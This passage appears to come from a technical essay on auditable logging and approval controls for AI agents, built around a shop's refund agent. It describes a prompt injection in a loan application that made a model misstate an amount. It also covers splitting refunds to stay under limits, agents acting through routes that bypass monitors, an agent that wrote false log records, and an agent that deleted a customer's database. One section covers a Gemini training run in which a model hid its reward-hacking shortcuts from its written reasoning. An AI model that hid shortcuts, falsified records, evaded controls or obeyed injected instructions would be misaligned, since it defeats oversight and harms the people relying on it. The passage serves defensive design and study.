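A signature also doesn't make a statement true. For example, a delivery firm can sign a statement that a parcel was returned when it never came back. Restricting the form of an answer doesn't make it true either. In Arslan's loan test, an instruction hidden in one application led the model to declare a loan of 4,000 euros instead of 40,000. A rule that accepted only numbers would have let this through, since 4,000 is a valid number. When Arslan replaced the model's judgement with a program that approved everything, Janus paid the 4,000 euros.

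Strict rules could even make approvals worse. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", where people who get too many requests approve them without proper review. If Ortiz gets 200 requests a day, the shop will have very little supervision even though all 200 signatures are valid.

These are good reasons not to demand proof of everything, but much weaker reasons not to demand proof of authority. When the application in Arslan's test claimed a branch manager's approval, the bank needed the model to ignore that claim until the manager confirmed it. That didn't require signed proof of every sentence in the application.

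Unproven text can still influence what an agent does within its permission. A customer who lies about a broken lamp may get a 150-dollar refund from a shop's agent, just as they might from a human assistant. The shop can decide how much of this to tolerate when it sets the agent's refund limit.

### More proof for riskier actions

The amount of proof can therefore depend on what the agent wants to do with the information. The shop might set these requirements:

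| The agent relies on | In order to | It needs |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's complaint | Draft a reply | Only a label marking the text as untrusted |
| A stored note about the customer | Decide whom to ask | The note's source and date |
| The price of an order | Set the refund amount | A figure taken directly from the payment company |
| A standing permission | Refund up to 200 dollars | A signed delegation that is still valid, with a daily limit |
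| Ortiz's approval | Refund more than 200 dollars | A single-use grant that names the charge and amount |

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual draft for the planned AUDIT working group, proposes a general format for such rules. Before each action, the system estimates the risk and works out how much assurance it needs. At the lowest level, the agent acts alone. At a middle level, it prepares a draft for a person to confirm, and at the highest, it waits for a person's authorisation. The log stores the estimated risk, the required level, the evidence that met it and whether the check came before the action.

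The required level also changes with experience. One failed check raises it immediately, while lowering it takes a sustained run of successes. This makes sense because a missed danger usually does more harm than some extra approvals. But Zagarella gives a second rule, which raises the level only when the share of passed checks falls below a threshold. The two rules can conflict: if the threshold is 90% and an agent passes 99 checks out of 100, the one failure raises the level under the first rule but not under the second. The first rule is safer, though it would make a busy agent with occasional harmless failures very slow.

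The risk estimate is the weakest part of the scheme, and Zagarella leaves its calculation to each operator. An attacker who makes a large refund look routine can reduce the proof required for it without triggering a refusal. Zagarella recommends watching for actions that suddenly need less assurance than similar ones did. Keeping untrusted text out of the estimate would also help, so that the wording of a complaint can't lower the refund's risk score.

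An agent could also split the 450-dollar refund into three of 150, each within its standing permission. The daily limit in the table would stop this only if it were below 450 dollars. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. With a rule against more than one refund on a charge, it could refuse the second 150-dollar refund and send the case to Ortiz.

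## Can the work wait for the record? What failure tests and cost measurements show

Whether a refund can wait for its log entry depends on how long the wait is and what happens to refunds when the log fails. Several engineers measured both in 2026. Their reported slowdowns range from almost none to more than a hundredfold, mostly because they compared different things.

### Acknowledged and durable

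When a program stores an entry in a database, the entry is acknowledged once the database replies that it has finished, and durable once it would survive a crash. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, first notes each change in a write-ahead log, a file from which it can rebuild its data after a crash. With synchronous commit, the default, PostgreSQL waits until this note is on disk before it replies. With asynchronous commit, it replies first and writes the note to disk a moment later, so a crash can erase entries that were acknowledged but not yet durable. EDB's *synchronous_commit v18* calls such entries "allegedly committed".

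The PostgreSQL manual, reproduced in Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit*, advises against asynchronous commit for programs that take outside actions that rely on the database keeping a record, such as a bank recording the cash that a machine pays out. It says the mode is acceptable for "event logging". An agent's log fits both descriptions, because it is an event log and the agent relies on its contents when it pays out 450 dollars. An engineer could easily treat it as only an event log and choose the wrong setting.

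Asynchronous commit loses entries but doesn't damage the ones that remain. PostgreSQL rebuilds its data in the original order, so a later entry never survives without the ones before it. A hash chain therefore still verifies after the loss.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no design can avoid the choice, because neither a queue nor a cryptographic proof closes the gap between telling the agent to go ahead and storing the entry. Beshane had earlier described an asynchronous recorder, but the program released with it did not reproduce the reported speeds. The rebuilt version returns a signed receipt showing whether the entry is durable, so a payment tool could refuse a refund if the receipt shows that it isn't.

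### Why the log and the agent can still disagree

Suppose the log safely stores the entry and replies "allow", but the network loses the reply. The log now contains an approved refund, but the agent hasn't received permission to make it. The agent could confirm each reply, but the network might lose the confirmation too, and then the log couldn't determine whether the reply had arrived.

Computer scientists know this as the coordinated attack problem, which *Common knowledge revisited* traces to Gray in 1978. Two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed a joint attack, and take the shortest such exchange. The enemy might capture its last messenger. The general who sent that messenger can't tell whether he arrived and will attack anyway, so the other general must also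 attack without receiving the message. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, proved that two generals need common knowledge to attack jointly, meaning that each knows of the attack, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Messages that might not arrive can't create common knowledge. For the same reason, no protocol can add an entry to the log and inform the agent of it in a single step over an unreliable network. A designer can only choose which mismatch to allow, and recording first allows entries for refunds that never happened.

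### How Oathpost decides on a refund

Shaw built Oathpost, a service that decides whether agents' tool calls may run, around the rule "no decision without a record". When the shop's agent asks to refund 450 dollars, Oathpost does the following:

1. It checks that it has the same version of the shop's rules as Open Policy Agent (OPA).
2. It reads recent call counts from Redis, a store that keeps its data in memory.
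3. It looks up the refund tool in PostgreSQL.
4. It evaluates the rules twice, in OPA and in its own code, and the results must agree.
5. It checks permissions, approvals, budgets and emergency stop switches.
6. It adds the decision to the shop's hash chain and waits for PostgreSQL to confirm the entry.
7. It builds the answer and sends it.

Oathpost produces its decision only after the sixth step succeeds. If a step fails, it replies "service unavailable", and the agent's client library either refuses the call or, if the operator has chosen to fail open, runs it and leaves a gap marker. As an exception, Oathpost can decide without Redis on calls from agents it merely observes.

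For Shaw, a complete record has five properties:

- Every decision that a client received is in the chain exactly once, with the same outcome.
- No request has more than one decision entry.
- Every decision entry belongs to a request that someone sent.
- The chain's numbers and hashes are correct.
- A fail-closed agent runs a call only after a recorded "allow". An observed agent that fails open leaves a decision entry or a gap marker for every call it runs.

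### Breaking the recorder in thirteen ways

Shaw tested the first four properties by running Oathpost 70 times, five without a fault and five with each of 13 faults. Each run lasted 75 seconds, with about 30 requests a second. Most faults began after 20 seconds and ended after 40. The client kept its own list of every answer it received, and a checking program compared this list with the chain afterwards.

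The clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. None of these decisions was missing from the chain. The checker also found no duplicates and no entries without a request, and all 70 chains verified. The table groups the faults by the part that failed:

| What failed | Decisions received | Refused or unanswered | Recorded, never delivered | Delivered late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
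| Database stopped, crashed or frozen | 25,218 | 8,199 | 31 | 595 |
| Network to the database cut | 17,047 | 5,231 | 47 | 371 |
| Network to the database slow | 17,137 | 5,141 | 205 | 567 |
| Storage for the log full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 |
| Oathpost itself crashed | 9,555 | 1,584 | 4 | 833 |
| OPA crashed or frozen | 16,716 | 5,562 | 0 | 0 |
| Redis crashed or frozen | 18,997 | 3,281 | 0 | 2,182 |

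A checker that never finds anything might be broken, so Shaw repeated the database crash five times with asynchronous commit. The five runs lost seven decisions, at least one in each run, while every chain still verified. Oathpost had sent the answers for those decisions between 2 milliseconds before and 75 milliseconds after the command to kill the database.

The log could lose the entry for the 450-dollar refund in the same way. With synchronous commit, a crash before the entry was saved would leave the agent without confirmation. A fail-closed agent would then hold the refund, and the customer would have to wait.

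Almost all of the 125,112 decisions came when no entry was at risk, so the total makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Shaw therefore counts faults. On statistics alone, five database crashes without a loss would be compatible with losing something in up to 45% of crashes. Better reasons for confidence are that the order of the steps explains why nothing was lost, and that losses appeared in all five runs when Shaw weakened the sixth step.

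The fifth property needed a separate test, in which a real client library made 17,810 calls while the database, Oathpost or Redis crashed. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded "allow", and every fail-open call left an entry or a gap marker. However, Oathpost fails open by default. A shop that kept this default would still issue the 450-dollar refund during an outage and record only a gap marker.

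### Entries for refunds that never happened

The faults produced the mismatch that recording first allows between the recorded decision and what the client receives. Oathpost recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client, which accounted for 17% of unanswered requests. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those delivered, arrived after the client library's two-second timeout. One request was refused even though its approval was in the chain.

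Suppose the agent requests a decision on the refund, waits two seconds and gives up. The database recovers a moment later, and Oathpost records "allow". Because the chain lists decisions rather than executions, an auditor who reads it as a list of payments will count 450 dollars that the shop never paid.

If the agent fails open, it issues the refund after two seconds and writes a gap marker, but Oathpost may still record a decision for the same call. The client library tests produced both entries for the same call 65 times, all during Redis crashes. Neither entry is false, but adding up governed and ungoverned actions would count these calls twice.

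Shaw proposes that the client send its deadline with the request, so that Oathpost can refuse a decision it can no longer deliver in time. Shaw also proposes that each gap marker refer to the decision the client gave up on. By reading the code, Shaw found that a retry could create a second entry if the database had saved the first one but crashed before confirming it. Oathpost would need to store the retry identifier together with the entry to prevent this. Shaw hasn't tested any of these repairs.

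### What the wait costs Oathpost

At 20 decisions a second, Oathpost took an average of 28.6 milliseconds per decision, including 12.9 milliseconds (45%) to add the entry to the chain. A user would hardly notice the delay, because the language model is much slower. In one set of Arslan's loan tests, Janus took a median of 111 milliseconds per application, compared with 1,351 for the model.

The limit on volume is more serious. An organisation's entries have to join its chain one at a time, and each one locks the end of the chain for about 13 milliseconds:

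1 second / 0.013 seconds ≈ 77 entries per second

In the full service the limit is lower. Shaw measured how many decisions a second the service could give one organisation while returning 99 out of 100 answers within half a second. The median of five attempts was 58.5, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9. At 58.5 a second, a shop could make about five million decisions a day, far more than most would need. PayPal's busiest workload, at 1,000 requests a second, would need about 18 such chains.

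Shaw attributes only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds to waiting for the disk and about 4.5 to messages between Oathpost and its database. The remaining 6 probably go mostly on preparing and hashing the entry. Giving up durability would therefore have gained this shop very little. Asynchronous commit raised the limit only from 58.5 decisions a second to 59.6. Shaw increased the load in steps of 20, so this test would have missed a modest difference, but even in a test of the chain alone the limit rose only from 77 entries a second to 96.

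Distance from the database matters much more, because each entry requires several exchanges with the database while the chain is locked. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange, Oathpost delivered about one decision a second. Shaw estimates that even 3 more milliseconds per exchange would roughly halve the limit, so an operator should keep the decision service and its database close together.

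A fail-closed operator also loses working time. A log that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and refunds stop during that time. Oathpost's strictest setting needs the database, Redis, OPA and Oathpost itself to be running. If each of the four worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, refunds would stop for nearly three hours a month. For most operators, this downtime probably matters more than the milliseconds of delay.

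### Two studies with much larger slowdowns

Beshane tested a recorder that used no network or separate database. On an Apple M4 Pro with four threads, it handled 27,193 requests a second when it left each signed entry in the operating system's memory, and about 242 when it waited for each one to reach the disk. The median wait rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Adding threads didn't increase the rate when the recorder waited for the disk, because a single lock assigns the entries their numbers. It completed about 243 entries a second with one, four or eight threads, while the median wait grew from 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds.

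Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured whole actions, such as updating a support ticket, and added safeguards in stages:

| Version | Actions per second, Linux | Actions per second, Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open, nothing durable | 318.81 | 20.57 |
| Refuses actions without valid permission | 319.16 | 21.50 |
| Also keeps a durable log of permissions | 163.21 | 11.65 |
| Full version | 41.94 | 3.00 |

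Refusing unauthorised actions did not measurably slow the system, and it blocked all 100 unauthorised actions that the fail-open version let through. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports a similar result for checks alone. Its gate keeps its state in memory and adds about 53 microseconds per action, or 0.03% of the duration of a 200-millisecond payment. The durable log in Xu's test halved the speed, and the full version ran at about one-seventh of the fail-open speed.

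That last step added more than recording. The full version stores the planned action before acting, gives each action an identifier so that the target can ignore a repeat, and, after a crash, checks with the target to find out what happened. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, each of the three simpler versions repeated the action in 117, and the full version never did. For the shop, each repeat could be a second 450-dollar refund.

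In another test, Xu switched off only the step that checks with the target. The system still repeated no actions, but in all 100 tests where it crashed just after acting, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A durable "about to refund" entry therefore helps most if the shop can check with the payment company afterwards whether the refund happened.

The full version writes its final evidence after the action and doesn't mark the action as complete until that evidence is stored. Xu made this write fail in 100 tests on each platform, and 75 of the actions stayed unresolved. A customer could have the money while the shop's system still listed the refund as in progress. An operator that records decisions before acting also needs a rule for results it can't record.

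### Why the figures don't line up

The slowdowns in the three studies look contradictory:

| Study | One operation | Faster version, per second | Slower version, per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw | A decision by a service with a separate database | 59.6 (asynchronous commit) | 58.5 (synchronous commit) | 1.02 times |
| Beshane | A signed entry written inside one program | 27,193 (left in memory) | 242 (written to disk) | 112 times |
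| Xu, Linux | A complete action on a test system | 318.81 (fail-open) | 41.94 (full version) | 7.6 times |

Beshane's ratio is so large because the program spends nearly all its time waiting for the disk. In Oathpost, the same kind of wait is mixed in with time spent on network messages, hashing and rule checks. Xu's slower version adds several safeguards at once, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from recording. The computers also differed, and Xu's Windows tests wrote to an external USB drive. Quoting only the 112 would greatly overstate how much durability slows a typical agent, whose model takes a second or more to choose each step.

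*Right to History* reports that recording each action in a log on a personal computer takes 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, most of it for storage. This is a fraction of the time Oathpost takes.

### Group commit, batches and parallel chains

The usual way to raise these limits without letting an agent act early is group commit, in which several entries share one write to disk. If each write takes 4 milliseconds, the disk can record 250 entries a second with one entry per write, or 5,000 with 20 per write. Each agent still waits until its own entry is on disk before acting.

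Group commit makes entries that arrive early wait longer. PostgreSQL's commit_delay setting briefly holds back a write so that others can join it. PostgreSQLCO.NF notes that the delay is wasted if no other entries arrive, so PostgreSQL applies it only when enough other transactions are active. A system with few entries would gain nothing from group commit, but it wouldn't need the extra capacity either. If the shared write fails, every action that depends on it has to wait.

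Oathpost can't currently benefit from group commit because it keeps the chain locked until the disk write finishes, so each shop never has more than one entry ready to write. Shaw suggests releasing the lock once the entry has its hash, and answering only after a shared write. Shaw also suggests moving the locked steps into the database, so that one message replaces four, but hasn't measured either change.

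Janus uses group commit, and its log reached 195,393 events a second with 256 programs writing at once. But Arslan calls the time per decision the more honest measure. A step that has to wait for its record took a median of 5.39 milliseconds on an idle system and 13.46 milliseconds with eight jobs running and 2,000 in the log. With 256 jobs running, it took almost 66 milliseconds. Most of the delay at that load came from updating Janus's working copy of the data, which group commit doesn't speed up.

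Signing entries in batches takes little time. Beshane's program built and signed a Merkle tree over 100,000 entries in 97 milliseconds, about a microsecond per entry. But until a batch closes, no signed root covers its entries, so a dishonest operator could drop them. A customer who had kept the receipt for one of those entries could still demand to see the entry.

An operator can also split the work among several chains. Four organisations, each with its own chain and its own copy of Oathpost, together reached 273.6 decisions a second at full load, about 3.1 times as many as one organisation. A single large shop could divide its own log in the same way and join the chains under a periodic Merkle root, but it would lose the single order of events. If Ortiz's approval were in one chain and the refund in another, the links alone wouldn't show which came first. The program that checks the log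 would also be more complicated. Splitting only the files isn't enough, because the entries in Beshane's recorder go to several files but still queue for numbers from a single lock.

PostgreSQL also lets a program choose the commit mode for each transaction. The shop could wait for the disk on refunds but not on order lookups. PostgreSQL recovers transactions in the order they were committed, so if a refund entry survives a crash, so do the lookup entries before it. A crash could erase only the lookup entries made since the last durable entry, which seems an acceptable loss unless the lookups are sensitive.

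### What a test on one laptop leaves open

All of Shaw's programs ran on a single Windows laptop that was also in ordinary use, and the slowest answers varied up to tenfold between repetitions. Shaw built both the service and the checker. The tests showed that the checker can detect missing decisions, but they didn't show that it can detect duplicates or invented entries. No fault test included a request that Oathpost refused under a binding rule. Shaw also didn't test the common design that answers first and records later, so the study can't show how much that design would lose under the same faults.

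More importantly, Shaw's tests didn't include a power failure. The operating system kept running, as it did in Arslan's crash tests, so Shaw's crashes show that the entries had left PostgreSQL's own memory, but not that they had reached the disk. Arslan warns that the virtual disk in Docker Desktop, which was used for Janus's timings, may confirm a write that hasn't happened. Shaw's database also ran under Docker Desktop, so the real wait for the disk could be longer than 2.5 milliseconds.

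Shaw also assumes that the operator is honest and that every call goes through Oathpost.

### A test that waits for an outside anchor

None of these studies measured how well an agent works when it has to wait until an outside party holds the log's fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports that signing an anchor takes about 26 milliseconds, but the agent keeps working in the meantime. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) reports that checking existing anchors added 24.5 milliseconds, or 46%, to a request, though looking up an existing anchor is much quicker than waiting for a new one.

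At least one system makes some actions wait for the record. *Airlock* (2026) describes a ledger for agents in closed-off environments. The ledger records new web connections synchronously and sends one anchor for each group of records. It also adds an entry every ten seconds when nothing is happening, so a reader can distinguish an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped anchoring.

This is group commit with an outside party in place of the disk, so high volume needn't be the problem. Suppose witnesses take one second to sign, and the log submits each new checkpoint as soon as the previous one is signed. A refund that arrives during one round joins the next, so it waits between one and two seconds, or 1.5 on average. Sixty refunds that arrive during the same round share a checkpoint and wait no longer than a single refund would.

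A test that could settle the matter would compare four versions of the same refund agent. One would act first and record later, one would wait for the local disk, one for an outside anchor, and one for several witnesses. The testers would run the database on a separate machine and cut that machine's power while refunds were going out. They would also block the network to the witnesses and, in some runs, have the operator delete the newest entries. They would need to decide in advance when an anchor counts. For a public ledger, Brömme suggests counting it once outsiders can verify that the ledger includes the fingerprint and, where applicable, can no longer drop it.

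Afterwards, someone other than the system's builder would compare each log with the payment company's list and count the refunds that were missing, repeated or blocked. Racioppi plans to do part of this for *Mandato* by restarting the proxy and interrupting the decision service, then checking that every call the tools received has a log entry. Even one missing entry would count as a defect. This check would also catch calls that bypassed the log, which Shaw's checker couldn't do.

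A wait of a second or two seems acceptable for a 450-dollar refund that has already waited for Ortiz. It is harder to predict how many refunds the shop would have to hold back when too few witnesses were online, and the free witnesses running today are too new to provide that figure.

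## What a proved record leaves unproved, and who should bear the doubt

A shop could adopt every safeguard described so far and still be unable to prove a simple promise to its customers. Suppose its log has a hash chain, outside witnesses sign each checkpoint, and no refund goes out before its entry is safe. The shop announces that a manager approves every large refund. An auditor can't check this claim because the shop hasn't said what counts as large, which months it means or whose records to use.

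### Claims that an auditor can check

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if it fixes four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The shop might therefore claim that every refund above 200 dollars that its agent made in November had a manager's prior approval, as version 7 of its refund policy requires. It would name the payment company's list as the record of refunds and the approval system's log as the record of approvals. Zhao adapts this approach from accountants, who check that there are suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before accepting some kinds of work. The claim "Our agent is safe" would fail that check because it gives no suitable criteria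 for judging safety.

An auditor can reach three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. It is supported if they show that the auditor has a record of every action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### The March emails

The email backed only by a click comes from Zhao's teaching case, in which a firm uses an agent to summarise documents and email them. The firm says "a person approves every external email". Under its policy P-7, the agent may send an attachment outside the firm only after a person approves a grant specifying the recipient and the attachment's hash.

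The auditable version concerns only the attachments that the agent emailed to outsiders in March, and states that each of those emails met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the firm's statement, because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. Three logs bear on it: the agent's own, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Zhao considers five states of the evidence:

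| What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings don't show which emails went out |
| Email tx-19: all three logs agree, and the approval came first | This email complied |
| Email tx-23: a click in the chat window, a delivery, and no grant in a complete server log | A violation, so the claim is contradicted |
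| Email tx-31: no grant in the agent's entry, and the server lost its log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
| A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four from the same account | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

The verdict on tx-23 depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period when someone could have approved the email. If the lost hour had fallen before tx-23 went out, the missing approval might have been in it, and tx-23 would be undecidable too.

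It also depends on the agent's honesty. The gateway shows only that tx-23 was sent from an account that people may share with the agent. The agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. Without that entry, tx-23 would have looked like the unexplained fourth email, and the claim would have been undecidable instead of contradicted. An operator that loses nothing from an undecidable verdict therefore gains by keeping a worse log.

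### Two histories with the same records

Zhao proves that a log written only by the audited party cannot support the claim that every action complied. The refund agent can illustrate the argument.

Suppose that in one possible history, w₁, the agent makes two refunds in November, both with approval. In another, w₂, it makes the same two refunds and a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log. Write R(w) for the records the auditor reads in history w, and V for the rule that turns records into a verdict. The two logs are identical, so the verdicts must be too:

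R(w₁) = R(w₂), so V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂))

The claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂, so "supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict therefore has to return "undecidable" in both.

This argument holds however well the operator seals the log. Signatures, hash chains and witnessed checkpoints cover the entries the operator submitted, which are the same in both histories. Dai and colleagues' experiment showed this limit in practice when a hash chain accepted all 28 of aider's false records. A similar proof applies to approvals. If only the harness recorded that Ortiz approved 450 dollars, the same records are also consistent with Ortiz having approved nothing.

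A second writer's records can let the auditor tell the two histories apart, as they do here because the payment company's list contains three refunds in w₂. If the approval system's log is complete and has no entry for the third refund, then that refund went out without approval in every history that fits the evidence. One unapproved refund is enough to contradict the claim, whereas supporting it takes evidence about every refund.

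### How far to trust the second writer

The proof seems sound, but its assumptions are strong. Zhao's model assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents one. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them, that the audited party can't alter what they write, and that an approval from a signed-in account always comes from the account's owner.

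Accuracy is the hardest of these to guarantee. Suppose the mail gateway fails to log one delivery in a thousand, and the agent sends 2,000 emails in March. On average, two would be missing from the log, so an auditor could say that nearly all the emails complied, but not that all of them did. Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality, which accountants use to decide how much error to tolerate, so the scheme has no verdict for "almost certainly". Applied strictly, it would probably return "undecidable" for most large systems. A claim that at least 99.9% of emails complied might be more useful to a buyer, but it would need a different rule.

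An unreliable authorization server can also make an honest agent look guilty. If the server loses the record of a grant, a properly approved email looks like a violation. The tools that expose lost or altered entries in the agent's log are therefore worth using on the server's log too. Numbered grants and checkpoints held by outsiders would reveal a lost grant, but not one that the server never recorded.

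Whether the second writer is independent also depends on who is being audited. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the gateway's. That may satisfy an internal auditor who is investigating the team that runs the agent. But if a client is suing the whole firm, the firm is the audited party and has written all three logs, so the proof applies again. The payment company's list would still help in a dispute with the shop, because the shop doesn't run the payment company.

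The other assumptions can fail too. Aider's false records included invented sentences, so an agent's log could presumably contain an invented email. Someone could also use an approver's unlocked computer. Zhao hasn't tested the method but proposes a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete selected records, and count the correct verdicts.

### Actions that bypass the recorder

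Support also requires that the agent can't act without going through the second writer. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, tested this for several controls in current use. They list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, from none to one inside the operating system's kernel. In their analysis, five of the routes escape every arrangement outside the kernel. For example, an agent can hand a job to the computer's scheduler, which runs it outside the agent's processes.

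In the experiments, a real harness replayed a fixed set of 15 actions with no language model involved. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with each control's own. Two of the arrangements had almost opposite blind spots:

| Arrangement | Tool calls checked, of 7 | Other actions checked, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's permission checks plus Microsoft's gateway | 7 | 0 |
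| ActPlane, a control inside the kernel | 0 | 7 |

The other actions included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections directly. Together, the two arrangements would apparently have checked 14 of the 15 actions. ActPlane missed the remaining action, a type of network message, because of a known gap in what it monitors. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different levels, but they didn't test this combination.

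The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the findings about the other routes rest on analysis. The researchers compiled the list of routes with help from two AI models, and nobody can be sure the list is complete. An action counts as "checked" if it reached the control, even if the control made the wrong decision. A kernel record contains file names and network addresses but not the content of messages, so it could show that the agent contacted the payment company without showing that the agent asked for 450 dollars.

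This is less of a problem for refunds, because every refund has to reach the payment company, whichever route the request took through the shop's computers. A record of effects can therefore be more complete than a record of attempts. But many actions, such as reading a confidential file, leave no comparable trace with an outsider.

### Wrong amounts and hurried approvals

An action can pass through every recorder and still leave a misleading entry. In Arslan's test, the model declared a 40,000-euro loan as 4,000 euros. Another application asked for 4,000 euros in its main text and 60,000 in a footnote, and the model again declared 4,000. When the same model later judged the applications, it rejected both. It noticed the footnote but missed the discrepancy in the 40,000-euro application, which it rejected only because no purpose was given.

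When a program that approved everything replaced the model, Janus paid four loans in one run and three in another even though the applications didn't support the declared amounts. Each payment followed the rules, since a declared amount of 4,000 euros, for example, is below the 5,000-euro limit. An auditor who recomputed the verdicts would find them all correct. Arslan's later runs also logged hashes of what the model had read. An auditor with the original application could use the hash to confirm that it was the right document, but would still have to read it to find the error.

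Approvals have a similar weakness. In Janus, the signature on a person's answer covers the answer but not the facts on that person's screen. An attacker who altered the message on its way to Ortiz could display 45 dollars and collect a valid approval for 450. If Ortiz's device also signed the text it displayed, the difference would be visible.

Even that wouldn't show that Ortiz had read the text. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Zhao points out that neither a click nor a grant is evidence of this. To reduce prompt fatigue, *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends saving people's attention for actions that are consequential or hard to undo.

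A log could at least include how long the request was on the screen. If Ortiz approved twenty refunds in twenty seconds, an auditor could reasonably doubt that anyone had considered them. A slow approval would prove very little, because Ortiz might have been away from the screen.

### What a model's written reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator will look there to learn why they acted. A model provider's copy could prove that the model wrote "the customer returned the lamp" before it proposed the refund, but not that this was why it proposed the refund. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer.

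Google found that training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, tricks that earn a good score without properly doing the task, to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to such tricks became 61% less frequent over the run, while solution features associated with them became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

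This could badly mislead a reader, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and mentioned 80. A reader who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

This was one small run, and Google didn't use it for any production model. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. But the model already left out one shortcut in nine when the run began, so avoiding the penalty wouldn't make its reasoning a complete account.

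Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. Some of a model's reasoning may never become text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

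Written reasoning is still worth keeping, because a sentence like "I'll skip the approval because it takes too long" would be a good reason to investigate. But an investigation shouldn't stop just because the model wrote nothing like that. Where possible, a shop should write its policies so that compliance depends on amounts and approvals, which other parties can confirm, and not on the agent's motives.

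### Who pays when the record is missing

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. It usually falls on the person who complains, because whoever makes an accusation normally has to prove it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* objects that this puts the burden on the people least able to inspect the system. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents it examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only one clearly showed a way for people to contest an action. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have complaint procedures they don't publish.

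Courts sometimes move the burden to the party that lost the evidence. Under the US federal rules for civil cases, a court may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that should have preserved it, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was careless, the court can order milder measures to repair the harm to the other side. The storage migration that destroyed the firm's grant log would probably not justify the presumption. A rule about lost evidence also may not help with an entry that a harness never wrote.

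Contracts don't help customers much either. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. After an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database, Replit's chief executive promised a refund that the company was not obliged to pay.

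### A deposit that pays out if the log is gone

Hua and colleagues propose that an agent's provider put money behind specific promises. They call this insurance, but it works more like a security deposit, since nobody pools risks. Suppose the shop rents its refund agent from a provider that promises no refund above 200 dollars without approval:

1. The provider writes the promise as a program that reads a log and reports whether the agent broke the rule. It records the payout and hashes of the program and its settings on a public ledger, and leaves a deposit there.
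2. Recording software in the harness logs each tool call and approval. After every entry it sends the shop a signed checkpoint, and it regularly posts checkpoints to the ledger.
3. If the shop suspects a violation, it files a claim and puts down a bond, which discourages baseless claims.
4. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the checkpoints and runs the program.
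5. If the agent broke the rule, the shop receives the payout and gets its bond back. If not, the provider keeps the bond.

If the log doesn't arrive in time or doesn't match the checkpoints, the shop wins as though the verifier had found a violation, so the provider can't save money by losing the evidence.

The researchers tested the system's ability to recognise violations on three sets of tasks. AgentDojo contains attacks on agents, τ³-bench simulates airline and retail customer service, and ClawsBench simulates office work. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench they also tried better logging, which included a tool for requesting the user's consent and storing the answer as structured data:

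| Tasks | Runs with violations | Detected | Detected with better logging | False alarms with better logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93.4% | not tested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 17.9% | 59.9% | 1 of 53 |
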